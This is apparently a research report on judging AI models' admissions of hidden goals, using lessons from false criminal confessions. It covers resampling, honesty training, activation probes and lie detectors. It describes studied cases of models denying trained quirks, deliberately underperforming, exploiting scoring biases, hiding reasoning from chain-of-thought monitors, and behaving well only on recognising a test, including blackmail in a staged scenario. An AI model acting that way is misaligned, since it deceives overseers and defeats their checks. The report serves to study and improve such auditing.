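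A confession can also change to fit new evidence. Jamie Lee Peterson of Michigan confessed to a murder, but DNA tests excluded him. He then said he had committed it with another man. In Garrett's 66 cases, 19 people were convicted even though DNA tests had already excluded them. Prosecutors explained the results away, for example by suggesting that an 11-year-old murder victim had been sexually active.

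### What the legal safeguards achieve

The common-law rule of *corpus delicti* ("the body of the crime") requires some evidence apart from the confession that a crime took place. It protects people who confess to imaginary crimes, such as the killing a specialist invented for David MacKenzie, but does little for someone who falsely confesses to a real one. At Bruce Godschalk's trial for two rapes in Pennsylvania, the judge told the jury that the other evidence did not have to point to Godschalk. He spent 15 years in prison before DNA cleared him.

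In *Opper v. United States* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that federal prosecutors must produce substantial independent evidence that a defendant's statements are trustworthy, though they need not prove the whole crime without those statements. This standard is closer to what matters because it concerns whether the confession is true, not just whether a crime occurred. Garrett writes that courts applying such a standard accept very little evidence in practice. They also risk treating details supplied by the police as signs of reliability.

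Video recording has better evidence behind it. Kassin and colleagues describe three experiments with police:

- Officers who knew that a camera was recording them used less minimization on mock suspects than officers who did not know.
- Officers who questioned innocent mock suspects left many of their own tactics out of their written reports. People who read the reports were more likely to think the suspects guilty than people who read full transcripts.
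- Investigators told some of 122 real suspects, chosen at random, that they were being recorded. None of those suspects refused to continue, and they were as likely to confess as the others.

These results suggest that recording restrains officers and helps outsiders judge what happened, without silencing suspects. About 30 US states now require it for at least some crimes. But the recording has to cover the whole interrogation. Police had recorded part of the questioning in 22 of the 38 cases from 2010, usually after the suspect had agreed to confess. Of all 66 people, apparently only Johnny Williams was recorded throughout, and he could say nothing about the crime beyond "I guess I did it."

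A complete recording is useful only if someone acts on it. The judge in Vasquez's case had a recording of detectives feeding Vasquez facts but still admitted a later confession, after which Vasquez pleaded guilty. By contrast, when James Trainum, a detective in Washington, D.C., reviewed his own tape, he realised that he had shown a suspect so much of the evidence that she could repeat it in a false confession.

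Telling officers to withhold details is clearly not enough, because the Reid manual had given that advice for decades. Garrett proposes that a detective who does not know the facts should conduct the first interview. The logic is sound, but he does not present it as a tested method. The approach would fail if the suspect had already heard the facts from someone else. In Dennis Brown's case in Louisiana, the sergeant testified that he had not known the colour of the victim's couch until Brown told him. Brown was innocent, so if the sergeant was telling the truth, Brown had probably learned the colour from another officer.

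Kassin and colleagues also recommend keeping witnesses and forensic examiners from learning about a confession. The evidence for this is indirect. In the experiments, people judged differently when they knew of a confession, so hiding it should remove that influence. But the experiments do not show how well a busy police force could keep a confession secret, or how many wrongful convictions this would prevent.

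### Checking what an AI discloses

A language model that describes hidden goals in vivid terms has not shown inside knowledge, since an aligned model could assemble the same account from the stories and research in its training data. The vivid detail may still impress readers. Researchers analysed 20 known false confessions and found that all of them described sights and sounds from the supposed crime. Mock jurors convicted more often after reading a detailed confession than after reading a bare admission.

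A specific claim about an action is much better evidence. Suppose a model says that it weakened a security check in a particular file, and the developer looks there and finds a change that nobody had noticed. If there are 10,000 files, a model that knew nothing about the change would have a 0.01% chance of guessing the right one. If a model that had made the change would name the file half the time, the likelihood ratio would be 5,000. A prior probability of 5% that this model was responsible would then rise to about 99.6%.

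But the model could have found someone else's change by searching the code, or read about it in a bug report. If the chance of this is just 1%, the formula above gives a ratio of about 50, and the probability that the model made the change drops to about 72%. The developer should therefore check the records of who edited the file and when. The date matters because a model could make the change shortly before reporting it, either to make its admission believable or to collect a payment for evidence.

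Developers are better placed than detectives to rule out contamination. They can usually save every word of a conversation and list the files a model could open. They can also assign the questioning to a person or another model that knows nothing about the incident. A questioner who knows the answer may repeat the mistake made in the Vasquez interrogation, rejecting each wrong file until the model names the right one. To measure how easily the details can be guessed, developers could ask the same questions of a model that had no access to the code.

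The people who examine the code should not know which model has confessed, because an ambiguous change may look like sabotage to a reviewer who has just read an admission. A developer could mix the suspect model's work with similar work by other models and remove the models' names. If another AI model does the reviewing, the developer can leave the admission out of what it reads.

Corroborating evidence can prove an act without proving the goal behind it. A model might weaken a security check because it misunderstood an instruction, or because its training rewarded it for making a program pass its tests. Criminal courts have the same difficulty with intention, which they infer from the circumstances of the act. If a model made a series of changes that all helped it avoid monitoring, and hid them only from its reviewers, that would be better evidence of a misaligned goal than a single faulty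 file.

When a model admits only to having a goal, there may be no evidence to find. The developer could ask the model what it would do in new situations, then create them and see whether it does what it predicted. The developer would have to run these tests in new conversations that don't mention the admission, since the model might otherwise act out the character it has just described. Even then, a model waiting for an opportunity that the developer can't safely imitate might behave well in every test. Under a strict rule requiring evidence of an offence apart from the confession, the developer would have to dismiss that model's admission even though it was true.

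## Questioning an AI many times with its memory reset

By a second police interview, a suspect has heard the accusation, picked up some of what the police know and perhaps begun to doubt their own memory. An AI developer can instead restore a model to its state before the first question and repeat the question any number of times, which researchers call resampling. Answers to the same question can differ because a language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones.

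### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a model says it sabotaged a security check. The developer can run the same conversation many times with and without a single change, and any reliable difference in how often the model makes the admission must come from that change.

| What the developer changes | Result that would cast doubt on the admission |
|---|---|
| Asks a neutral question instead of a leading one | The admission disappears |
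| Removes the offer of a reward | The model admits the sabotage much less often |
| Withholds the name of the file | The model can't name the right file |
| Makes a control accusation, which is known to be false | The model admits to that just as often |
| Questions a similar model known to be innocent | That model admits the sabotage just as often |

Testing one change at a time can miss the effect of combining changes. In the cheating experiment described earlier, offering a deal raised the false confession rate by 8 percentage points and minimization raised it by 12, but using both raised it by 37. A developer can feasibly test every combination. Four changes, each either made or not, give 16 combinations, so testing each one 100 times would take 1,600 runs.

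The effect of wording is the hardest to interpret, because true admissions also depend on it. The 14 models with trained quirks in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* had also learned to deny them. The researchers asked each model 50 questions, four times each, under three sets of background instructions. On average, the models admitted their quirks in about 4%, 7% or 22% of answers, depending only on the instructions. The low rates did not indicate innocence, since every model had a quirk.

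The content of an admission matters because the control model, which had no planted quirk, falsely claimed some quirks more often than others. Under the instructions that produced the most admissions, it claimed 12 of the 14 quirks in at most 1.5% of its answers, but it claimed the other two, building emotional bonds with users and promoting itself, in up to 16.5%. Models that had learned those two quirks admitted them in 100% and 97% of answers, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 6. A quirk that flawed models admitted in 60% of answers and the control in 1.5% would have a ratio of 40.

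### What a thousand runs measure

If a model makes an admission in half of 1,000 runs of one prompt, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

or about three percentage points. The developer then knows quite precisely how often the model gives this answer to this prompt, but not whether the answer is true. If a leading question or a habit from training biases the model towards admitting things, it does so in all 1,000 runs. Someone who steps on a faulty scale 1,000 times gets a very precise wrong weight.

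The 1,000 runs are also a poor guide to how the model would answer other versions of the question, because runs of the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 0 if the choice of prompt makes no difference and 1 if each prompt always gets the same answer. For estimating the average admission rate across prompts, n runs of one prompt are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

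independent runs. With n = 100 and ρ = 0.2, this effective number is 100 / 20.8, or about 5. More runs of that prompt barely help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 in this case.

Using more prompts helps much more. The table assumes a ρ of 0.2 and an average admission rate of about 50%. The margins for a single prompt are rough.

| Prompts | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective number | Margin of error |
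|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 5 | ±45 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | ±44 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 36 | ±16 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | ±10 points |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 125 | ±9 points |

How researchers count admissions also matters. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) gave models 100 prompts about their hidden behaviour and took five answers to each. They counted a prompt as a success if any of the five answers was right. In an example they give, 45% of answers are right but 90% of prompts count as successes. This measure is sensible for an auditor who needs only one good lead, but false admissions add up in the same way. A model that makes a false admission in 10% of its answers, independently each time, would make at least one on 41% of prompts.

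### Why copies are not independent witnesses

If ten strangers who saw a robbery describe the same man, their agreement is strong evidence because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Ten runs of one model could easily all make the same mistake because they share the same training.

Counting ten admissions from one model as ten pieces of evidence would therefore repeat the mistake analysts made with Curveball's reports. In the invented example near the start of this report, counting this way would raise the probability of misalignment from 5% to 99.97%. If each model always gives the same answer, the correct figure is 14%, the same as after a single admission.

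Almost all copies of a model can confidently give wrong answers. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński tried it on two models whose hidden behaviour it failed to detect. One of them switched to French in response to a trigger word. In at least 99% of the answers, the models confidently named some wrong behaviour.

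In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) suggest questioning a model several times and treating details that appear in most runs as true. They used ten runs and accepted a detail if it appeared in at least five. This works well against occasional errors. If a false detail has a 20% chance of appearing in each run, it has only about a 3% chance of passing. But a false detail that appears 70% of the time has a 95% chance of passing, so the rule makes a common error look more certain than it is.

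Disagreement between runs can be more informative than agreement. If a model says that it altered a file but names a different file each time, it is probably guessing. If it names the same file each time, the answer may be based on real information, or that file may be the obvious guess. Copies that have worked on different projects can partly corroborate each other because they may have encountered different events, but they would still interpret those events with the same biases.

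### Tests, shared strategies, roles and rare answers

Resetting a model's memory stops it from learning from earlier questions, but it could still recognise a test from the question itself and give the same misleading answer in every run. *Did you lie?* lists this as an unsolved problem for lie detection. Comparisons with deliberately flawed models don't solve it, because according to *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* no existing model of this kind reliably uses strategy to evade an audit.

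Police separate suspects so that they can't agree on a story. Separating copies of a model achieves little, because they could reason their way to the same story without communicating. An indirect question may get around this. For *Did you lie?*, researchers trained a model to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. The model denied knowing when asked directly, but it used feminine forms when asked to translate a passage that included "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French. A model that saw the purpose of the question could have avoided the feminine forms.

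*Did you lie?* warns that a role-playing prompt may lead a model to sincerely adopt a false belief, so an admission from a model playing a rebellious machine may reveal nothing about its own goals. Removing the role and asking again is a useful but inconclusive check, because the 14 models with real quirks also admitted them more often under some instructions than others. The developer should also give the same role to a model known to be sound. If that model makes the admission just as often, the role is enough to explain the admission.

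Questioning a model many times can produce a false admission by chance. If a model with no hidden goal falsely admits to having one in 0.1% of runs, the chance of at least one false admission in 1,000 runs is 63%. A researcher who publishes a single admission therefore needs to say how many runs it took to get it.

However, the rare answer is sometimes the true one. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which often produce false answers about censored subjects but occasionally produce correct ones. Accepting only the majority answer would discard the correct answer in such cases.

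More runs can help distinguish rare true admissions from false ones if the developer has a closely matched model without a hidden goal for comparison. Suppose models with a hidden goal admit it in 1% of runs, and models without one falsely claim to have it in 0.1%. In 1,000 independent runs, a model with the goal would have about a 97% chance of making five or more admissions, compared with about 0.4% for a model without it.

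### What false offers and accusations cost

Being able to reset a model's memory and question it again also gives the model good reason to distrust whoever is questioning it. *Being honest with AIs* argues that AIs are badly placed to judge what is real, because people control their memories and inputs. Each fake offer makes a later genuine one harder to believe. A model whose memory has been reset also can't remember that the developer kept its word last time.

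If a model can't tell real offers from fake ones and thinks one in 1,000 is real, a promised payment of $5,000 is worth an average of $5 to it. A misaligned model would probably not risk its goals for that amount.

The essay proposes three policies, which a developer could combine:

- Don't lie to models about deals or stage fake ones, but continue to use other kinds of invented test.
- Choose an "honesty string", a particular sequence of characters, and always tell the truth when it appears. The developer would remove it from ordinary users' messages so that they could not misuse it.
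- Compensate a model later if it harmed its own interests by helping, especially if someone had deceived it.

The essay judges past experiments by the first policy. It criticises one in which researchers offered something like a deal to a "sleeper agent", a model with deliberately hidden bad behaviour, and did not follow through when it confessed. It approves of another in which Ryan Greenblatt offered Anthropic's Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and the main promises were kept. But the prompt in that second experiment still contained false statements about how Anthropic trained Claude, so the essay suggests telling the model that other information may be inaccurate but that the specific promises will be kept.

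Control accusations can do less damage than fake offers. A developer can ask "Did you alter this file?" about a change that nobody made without lying, but it would be a lie to say that the logs prove the model made it. The developer could also warn the model that some accusations in the session are false, without saying which. The essay does not count similar warnings as deception. A warning might make the model quicker to deny everything, but the developer could measure this effect by asking the same questions without the warning.

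Fake rewards are harder to justify because developers can study real ones. They could pay in every run, or truthfully tell the model that they will pay in one randomly chosen run out of 100. The second method is cheaper but makes the offer less attractive. Fake rewards also make a genuine offer to a dangerous model less believable, and what developers learn from them is unlikely to justify that harm.

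According to the essay, a developer may reword a genuine offer until a model accepts it if the new wording helps the model understand the facts, but not if it works by creating false beliefs. If the model accepts only one version out of 1,000, the developer should check whether that version misled it.

The essay also points out that a paid admission with no supporting evidence still shows that the model can't be honest, aligned and well informed about its own goals all at once, because such a model would not claim to be misaligned. It could, however, be an aligned model that is mistaken about itself.

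### Training models to report on themselves

Developers can also train models to answer more honestly. They need to measure the effect on false admissions as well as true ones to find out whether this training makes admissions more accurate or only more frequent.

Li and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 385 factual questions. Each appeared twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and the model learned to say honestly whether its answer had been true. The researchers then gave both the original and trained models tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told them to keep it confidential. When later asked whether they had a hidden objective, the original model never admitted it, while the trained model nearly always did. When there was no secret objective, the trained model falsely claimed one at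 most 1% of the time.

In this experiment, training therefore made admissions more common, and they remained highly reliable. But the model could read its secret objective in its instructions, and a model may be unable to describe a goal it acquired in training. The trained version was also less obedient in general. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, it followed the instructions 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. Some of its admissions may therefore have come from ignoring the order to keep quiet, although Li and colleagues doubt this was the main cause.

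Another of their experiments suggests that this training teaches a model to report what it believes. It used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training the model to make correct admissions that contradicted its beliefs produced almost none of the wider improvement in honesty, while training it to make admissions that matched its mistaken beliefs restored much of that improvement. A model that is wrong about its own goals could therefore become more willing to make a sincere but false admission.

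Models seem able to learn about some of their own tendencies. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a model trained to make choices according to randomly generated preferences. Its reports of those preferences scored 0.83 for faithfulness, although nobody had trained it to report them.

The results are less encouraging for behaviour that developers have trained a model to hide. Shenoy and colleagues tested their add-on on two models that deliberately underperformed. With the add-on, 33.0% of these models' answers reported deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of answers from similar models that did not underperform. If those rates held for other models, one admission would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 and would raise the probability that a model was deliberately underperforming from 5% to only about 10%. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the add-on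 often falsely reports behaviours it learned about in its own training.

Kutsyk and Zieliński reduced such inventions by training a separate add-on for each model, using the data that had shaped the model's behaviour. Across eight models, the share of answers that named an invented behaviour fell from 59% with the earlier add-on to 29%. They also tested the French-switching model at five stages of its training. It seldom reported the behaviour before learning it, but did so on more than half of the prompts afterwards. This suggests that the reports depended on what the model had learned, not just on what was in the data.

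When a model becomes more honest after honesty training, the honesty examples may not be the reason. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, found that the best methods they tried were training on general examples of avoiding deception and using prompts that encourage honesty. But in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, training on ordinary chat data not designed to teach honesty also led to high honesty scores. Researchers therefore need to compare honesty training with ordinary training.

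OpenAI reports that with its confession method, a model disobeyed instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions before and after a newer version of this training. Models that had misbehaved became more likely to admit it clearly, while the answers of those that had behaved well changed little, as we would expect if training makes admissions more informative. The exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, where clear admissions became less common. In most of the missed cases the researchers examined, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a limit on its deployment.

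Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly when asked about a problem but stay silent about problems nobody thought to ask about. Broad questions don't fully solve this. Shenoy and colleagues put 100 general questions to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. The model admitted to 16 of the biases with the add-on and 2 without it. It never said that its aim was to get a high score.

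## Reading an AI's reasoning and internal states

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows a developer only how it answers. The developer can also examine the model's chain of thought (the reasoning many models write out before answering) and the numbers it computes while producing each word.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every token passes through a series of layers, and at each layer the model holds a list of several thousand numbers for it. An activation probe turns one of these lists, h, into a single score:

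score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Researchers find the weights w and the constant b by training on examples labelled honest or dishonest. They record the model's numbers for each example and use a standard statistical method to find weights that give the dishonest examples higher scores.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a probe trained on 306 pairs of examples. The examples in each pair contained the same true fact, but one began with an instruction to be honest and the other with an instruction to be dishonest. The researchers judged a new answer by averaging the probe's scores over all its tokens. A developer using such a probe also needs a threshold above which an answer counts as a lie. One common method is to choose the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary harmless answers.

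The polygraph relies on arousal, whereas training a probe finds whatever pattern best separates the two sets of examples, and that pattern may not be specific to lying. Every statement in the 306 pairs was true, so the probe learned to detect an instruction to deceive rather than a false statement.

### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

The AI Security Institute's *Did you lie?*, the source of the false-admission rates given earlier, is mainly a test of four lie detectors:

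- A chain-of-thought judge. GPT-5.5 Pro reads the conversation and the model's reasoning, but not the background instructions, which might contain an order to lie. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
- The Apollo probe, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others introduced in 2025. It works much like the probe described above.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, which is new. Researchers ask the model whether it has just lied, and the probe reads its internal state as it says yes or no. It can therefore flag a lie even when the model answers no.
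- The unrelated-questions classifier. Researchers ask 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie, and the classifier looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no.

The first test used 31 models told to lie, the largest about 500 times the size of the smallest. They answered quiz questions under 128 different instructions, half encouraging honesty and half encouraging lies. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally, because it presumably knew the truth in those cases. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

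The second test used 13 model organisms trained to lie, built from two of Alibaba's Qwen models. One type deliberately did badly on maths questions in English but not in other languages. The organisms discussed their hidden behaviour in their chain of thought and then denied it in their answers.

The table gives the median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning. The accuracy index, used earlier for the polygraph, is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer.

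| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | Accuracy index, told to lie | Accuracy index, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe was barely better than chance at classifying the trained models' answers, but it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. Part of the problem was therefore the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary chat. To choose a better one, a developer would need known lies from a similar model.

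The Did-You-Lie probe failed for a different reason. When the researchers merely instructed an ordinary Qwen model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85, so its lower score on the organisms seems to come from their training. The Apollo probe performed at chance even on the instructed model.

The chain-of-thought judge did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had discarded examples in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which gave a detector that reads reasoning an obvious advantage. The judge also needs some reasoning to read, and it scored only 0.53 in the first test on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't normally write out its reasoning before answering.

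### What an alarm would mean

Suppose that 5% of the models that deny having a hidden goal are lying, and that a detector is right about 82% of lies and 82% of honest denials. If it flags a denial, the odds that the model is lying are

(1 / 19) × (0.82 / 0.18) ≈ 0.24

or a probability of about 19%. For a detector that is right 65% of the time, the probability is about 9%.

Those figures depend on the two error rates being equal. A detector that caught only 31% of lies but flagged just 1% of honest denials would also have a balanced accuracy of 0.65, and its alarm would raise the probability to about 62%. Developers therefore need to know both rates, measured on questions like the ones they intend to ask.

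Small technical choices can change these rates greatly. Goldowsky-Dill and others reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a setting meant to flag 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and could match that result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the answers, but the method called for averaging the scores within each answer first. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

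Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The "weak hope" is that a detector can be one useful auditing tool among several, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. The "strong hope" is that it can support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a particular goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope far from achievable.

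The strong hope requires much better accuracy. If a developer starts with even odds that a denial is a lie, and a detector that is right 82% of the time passes it, there is still an 18% chance that the denial is a lie. The best probe tested on GLM 5.1, one of the more capable models in the study, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 at detecting lies told on instruction, which would leave a 9% chance if its two error rates were equal.

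They still see a reason to pursue the strong hope. A single harmful act can be hard to tell from a mistake, but a model carrying out a dangerous plan over many conversations would probably have to be aware of its goal in most of them, so there would be a belief to detect.

### Proving that a model believes otherwise

*Did you lie?* defines lying so that a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The model may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words as a reflex without representing them as false. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

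Some of the "lies" in earlier tests may have been correct answers. In one collection, an AI checker disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the examples labelled as lies. A detector that didn't flag those examples as lies may have been right.

The researchers checked their organisms with tasks in which the hidden belief mattered but nobody asked about it. Organisms trained to believe that the user was a particular gender relied on that belief in 60% of these tasks with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles. These results make it less likely that the organisms had merely learned a reflex, though the chain of thought may not reflect everything that determines an answer.

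Testing lie detectors on AI models is circular. To prove that a model is lying, researchers have to establish what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can expose. The measured accuracy may be too high for the models that matter most, whose lies no other method can expose.

Researchers can partly avoid the circle by relying on how a belief got into the model. If the instructions state a plausible fact, the model has probably accepted it. Many studies therefore use lies told on request. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. But researchers can't use instructions to learn what goals a model acquired by accident in training.

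### Obedience mistaken for truth

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined what probes respond to besides lying. They had three models play 15 characters who reject well-known facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They also collected the true answers that the models gave as ordinary assistants.

At first, each answer followed the instructions that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by detecting that the model was playing a character. The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same character's instructions. In a separate test, they asked simple questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told the model to answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this rule, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it.

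The table gives the accuracy index for four probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A figure below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Probe | Original instructions | Same character for both answers | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| DolusChat, trained on about 130,000 answers | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
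| The researchers' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The three older probes apparently treated obedience as a sign of truth. This could be a serious problem when someone presses a model to admit a hidden goal, because a model that has no such goal can comply only by lying. A probe with this fault might classify the false admission as true and an honest denial as false.

The new probe's perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, because its training included questions whose instructions demanded a wrong answer. Its score of 0.98 with the characters is more impressive. But all of these tests concerned facts and sums, not a model's own goals. There are probably other misleading patterns too. On Google's Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe did almost perfectly on the brackets test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character's instructions.

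### Lies that no researcher planted

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* studies Qwen3 models, which are a more natural test because their developer trained them to censor answers for its own reasons. The researchers compared several ways of recognising false answers, using 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

The simplest method, which worked very well, was to show a model its own answer as though another model had written it and ask whether it was accurate. The censored models did this almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model. Activation probes were about as accurate as this method for one of the two Qwen3 models and less accurate for the other, but they needed less compute.

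Asking for a confession worked less well. When the researchers asked the smaller model whether its last answer was inaccurate or biased in any way, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. An admission was therefore slight evidence that the answer had been truthful. Robert Matthews described the same problem in the interrogation of terrorists. The larger model's confessions were informative but included more false alarms than its verdicts on the disguised answers.

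The disguised question may not work for hidden goals. A model can use its knowledge of history to judge an answer about Tiananmen Square, whoever wrote the answer. But it has no comparable knowledge for judging another model's claim to have a secret objective, and if it doesn't recognise the claim as its own, it can't use what it knows about itself.

### Words a model is ready to say

A probe gives only a score, but a newer method produces words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which researchers at Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the "Jacobian lens". It looks for internal patterns that are "verbalizable", meaning that they make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. Leaving out a rescaling step, it calculates

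word scores = W × J × h

where h is again the list of numbers at one layer. J is the average effect that a small change in those numbers has on the model's final layer, measured over 1,000 sample texts. W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final numbers into words. The highest-scoring words indicate what the model is disposed to talk about, even if it never does.

Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a test of whether these patterns affect what a model says. Researchers asked Claude to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. The pattern therefore helped produce the answer.

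The lens also picked up signs of a planted flaw in a model that other researchers had trained to write sabotaged code. At the start of the model's reply to an ordinary coding request, the lens showed the words "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". It showed nothing similar for an unmodified model given the same request.

But such words need careful interpretation. "Fake" also appeared when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a staged story in which it could blackmail an executive, apparently because it recognised that the story was staged. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to that recognition, Claude sometimes did threaten blackmail. A model's reassuring behaviour in a test may therefore depend on its recognising the test.

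An interrogation could also cause incriminating words to appear on the lens. When researchers told Claude to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared on the lens. Telling it not to think about a concept still made that concept appear more than if nobody had mentioned it. A question about secret goals might bring up "secretly" even in a model that has none, so a reading taken during an ordinary task, as with the sabotaged code, is better evidence. The lens also handles only concepts that a single token can express, and Anthropic calls it an imperfect tool.

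Methods of this kind may become more important if written reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor was. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Astra was also less likely overall to break safety restrictions. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that auditors need methods that examine more than the chain of thought.

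### Lies and honest mistakes in admissions

Nearly all of this research tests whether detectors can catch false denials. Developers fear this error most, and it is fairly easy to produce by giving a model a flaw and training the model to deny it. False admissions have received much less attention. When Cooney and colleagues prepared the training data for their Did-You-Lie probe, they removed the cases in which an honest model falsely confessed to lying, so the probe was not trained on false confessions.

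A perfect lie detector would not have flagged Peter Reilly's false confession as a lie, because he believed it. For the same reason, it would not flag a model's mistaken admission.

| The AI is | The AI believes it is | An admission of misalignment is | A perfect lie detector would |
|---|---|---|---|
| misaligned | misaligned | true and honest | pass it |
| aligned | aligned | a lie | flag it |
| aligned | misaligned | an honest mistake | pass it |
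| misaligned | aligned | true by accident | flag it |

In the earlier invented example without a reward, 30 misaligned models and 190 aligned ones said they were misaligned, so an admission was about 14% likely to be true. If the 30 true admissions were sincere and half of the 190 false ones were lies, a perfect lie detector would remove the 95 lies and leave 30 true admissions and 95 honest mistakes. The probability would rise to only 24%. If all the false admissions were honest mistakes, the detector would remove none of them and the probability would stay at 14%.

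A model could realistically make an honest mistake about itself, because models seem to know little about how they in particular behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models saw the exact test questions and predicted how they would behave, and their predictions correlated at 0.24 with what they did. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour about as well (0.28), and other models' predictions about themselves matched a given model's behaviour better (0.35). A model may therefore sincerely describe AI systems in general when someone asks about its own goals. But the models also tended to understate their harmful behaviour, as mentioned earlier, which suggests that honest mistakes may produce false denials more often than false admissions.

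It can also be unclear whose belief determines whether an admission is a lie. Cooney and colleagues would not call a role-playing model's admission a lie if the role had made the model believe it. von Klinski and colleagues would call it a lie if it conflicted with what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Their rule works for facts because they kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly. It doesn't work for a hidden goal, because the developer doubts the ordinary assistant's denial.

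A proper test of false admissions would need true admissions, lies and honest mistakes. Researchers could use a harmless flaw whose presence they can check, such as a habit of recommending one airline. The true admissions would come from models trained to have the habit. For lies, researchers could offer a reward to a model without the habit for claiming to have it, and keep the cases in which its reasoning showed that it knew the claim was false. For honest mistakes, they could train another model on documents that falsely attribute the habit to it, then confirm that it treated this as fact in unrelated tasks but still recommended airlines impartially. The last check is essential because the documents might give the model the habit they describe.

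The three groups' admissions would have to match in wording and in the pressure to make them, or a probe could succeed by detecting obedience. The researchers would also need to set the probe's threshold using statements that models make about themselves. A good lie detector should then separate the lies from the other two groups. To separate the honest mistakes from the true admissions, the researchers would have to look at which airlines the models recommend.
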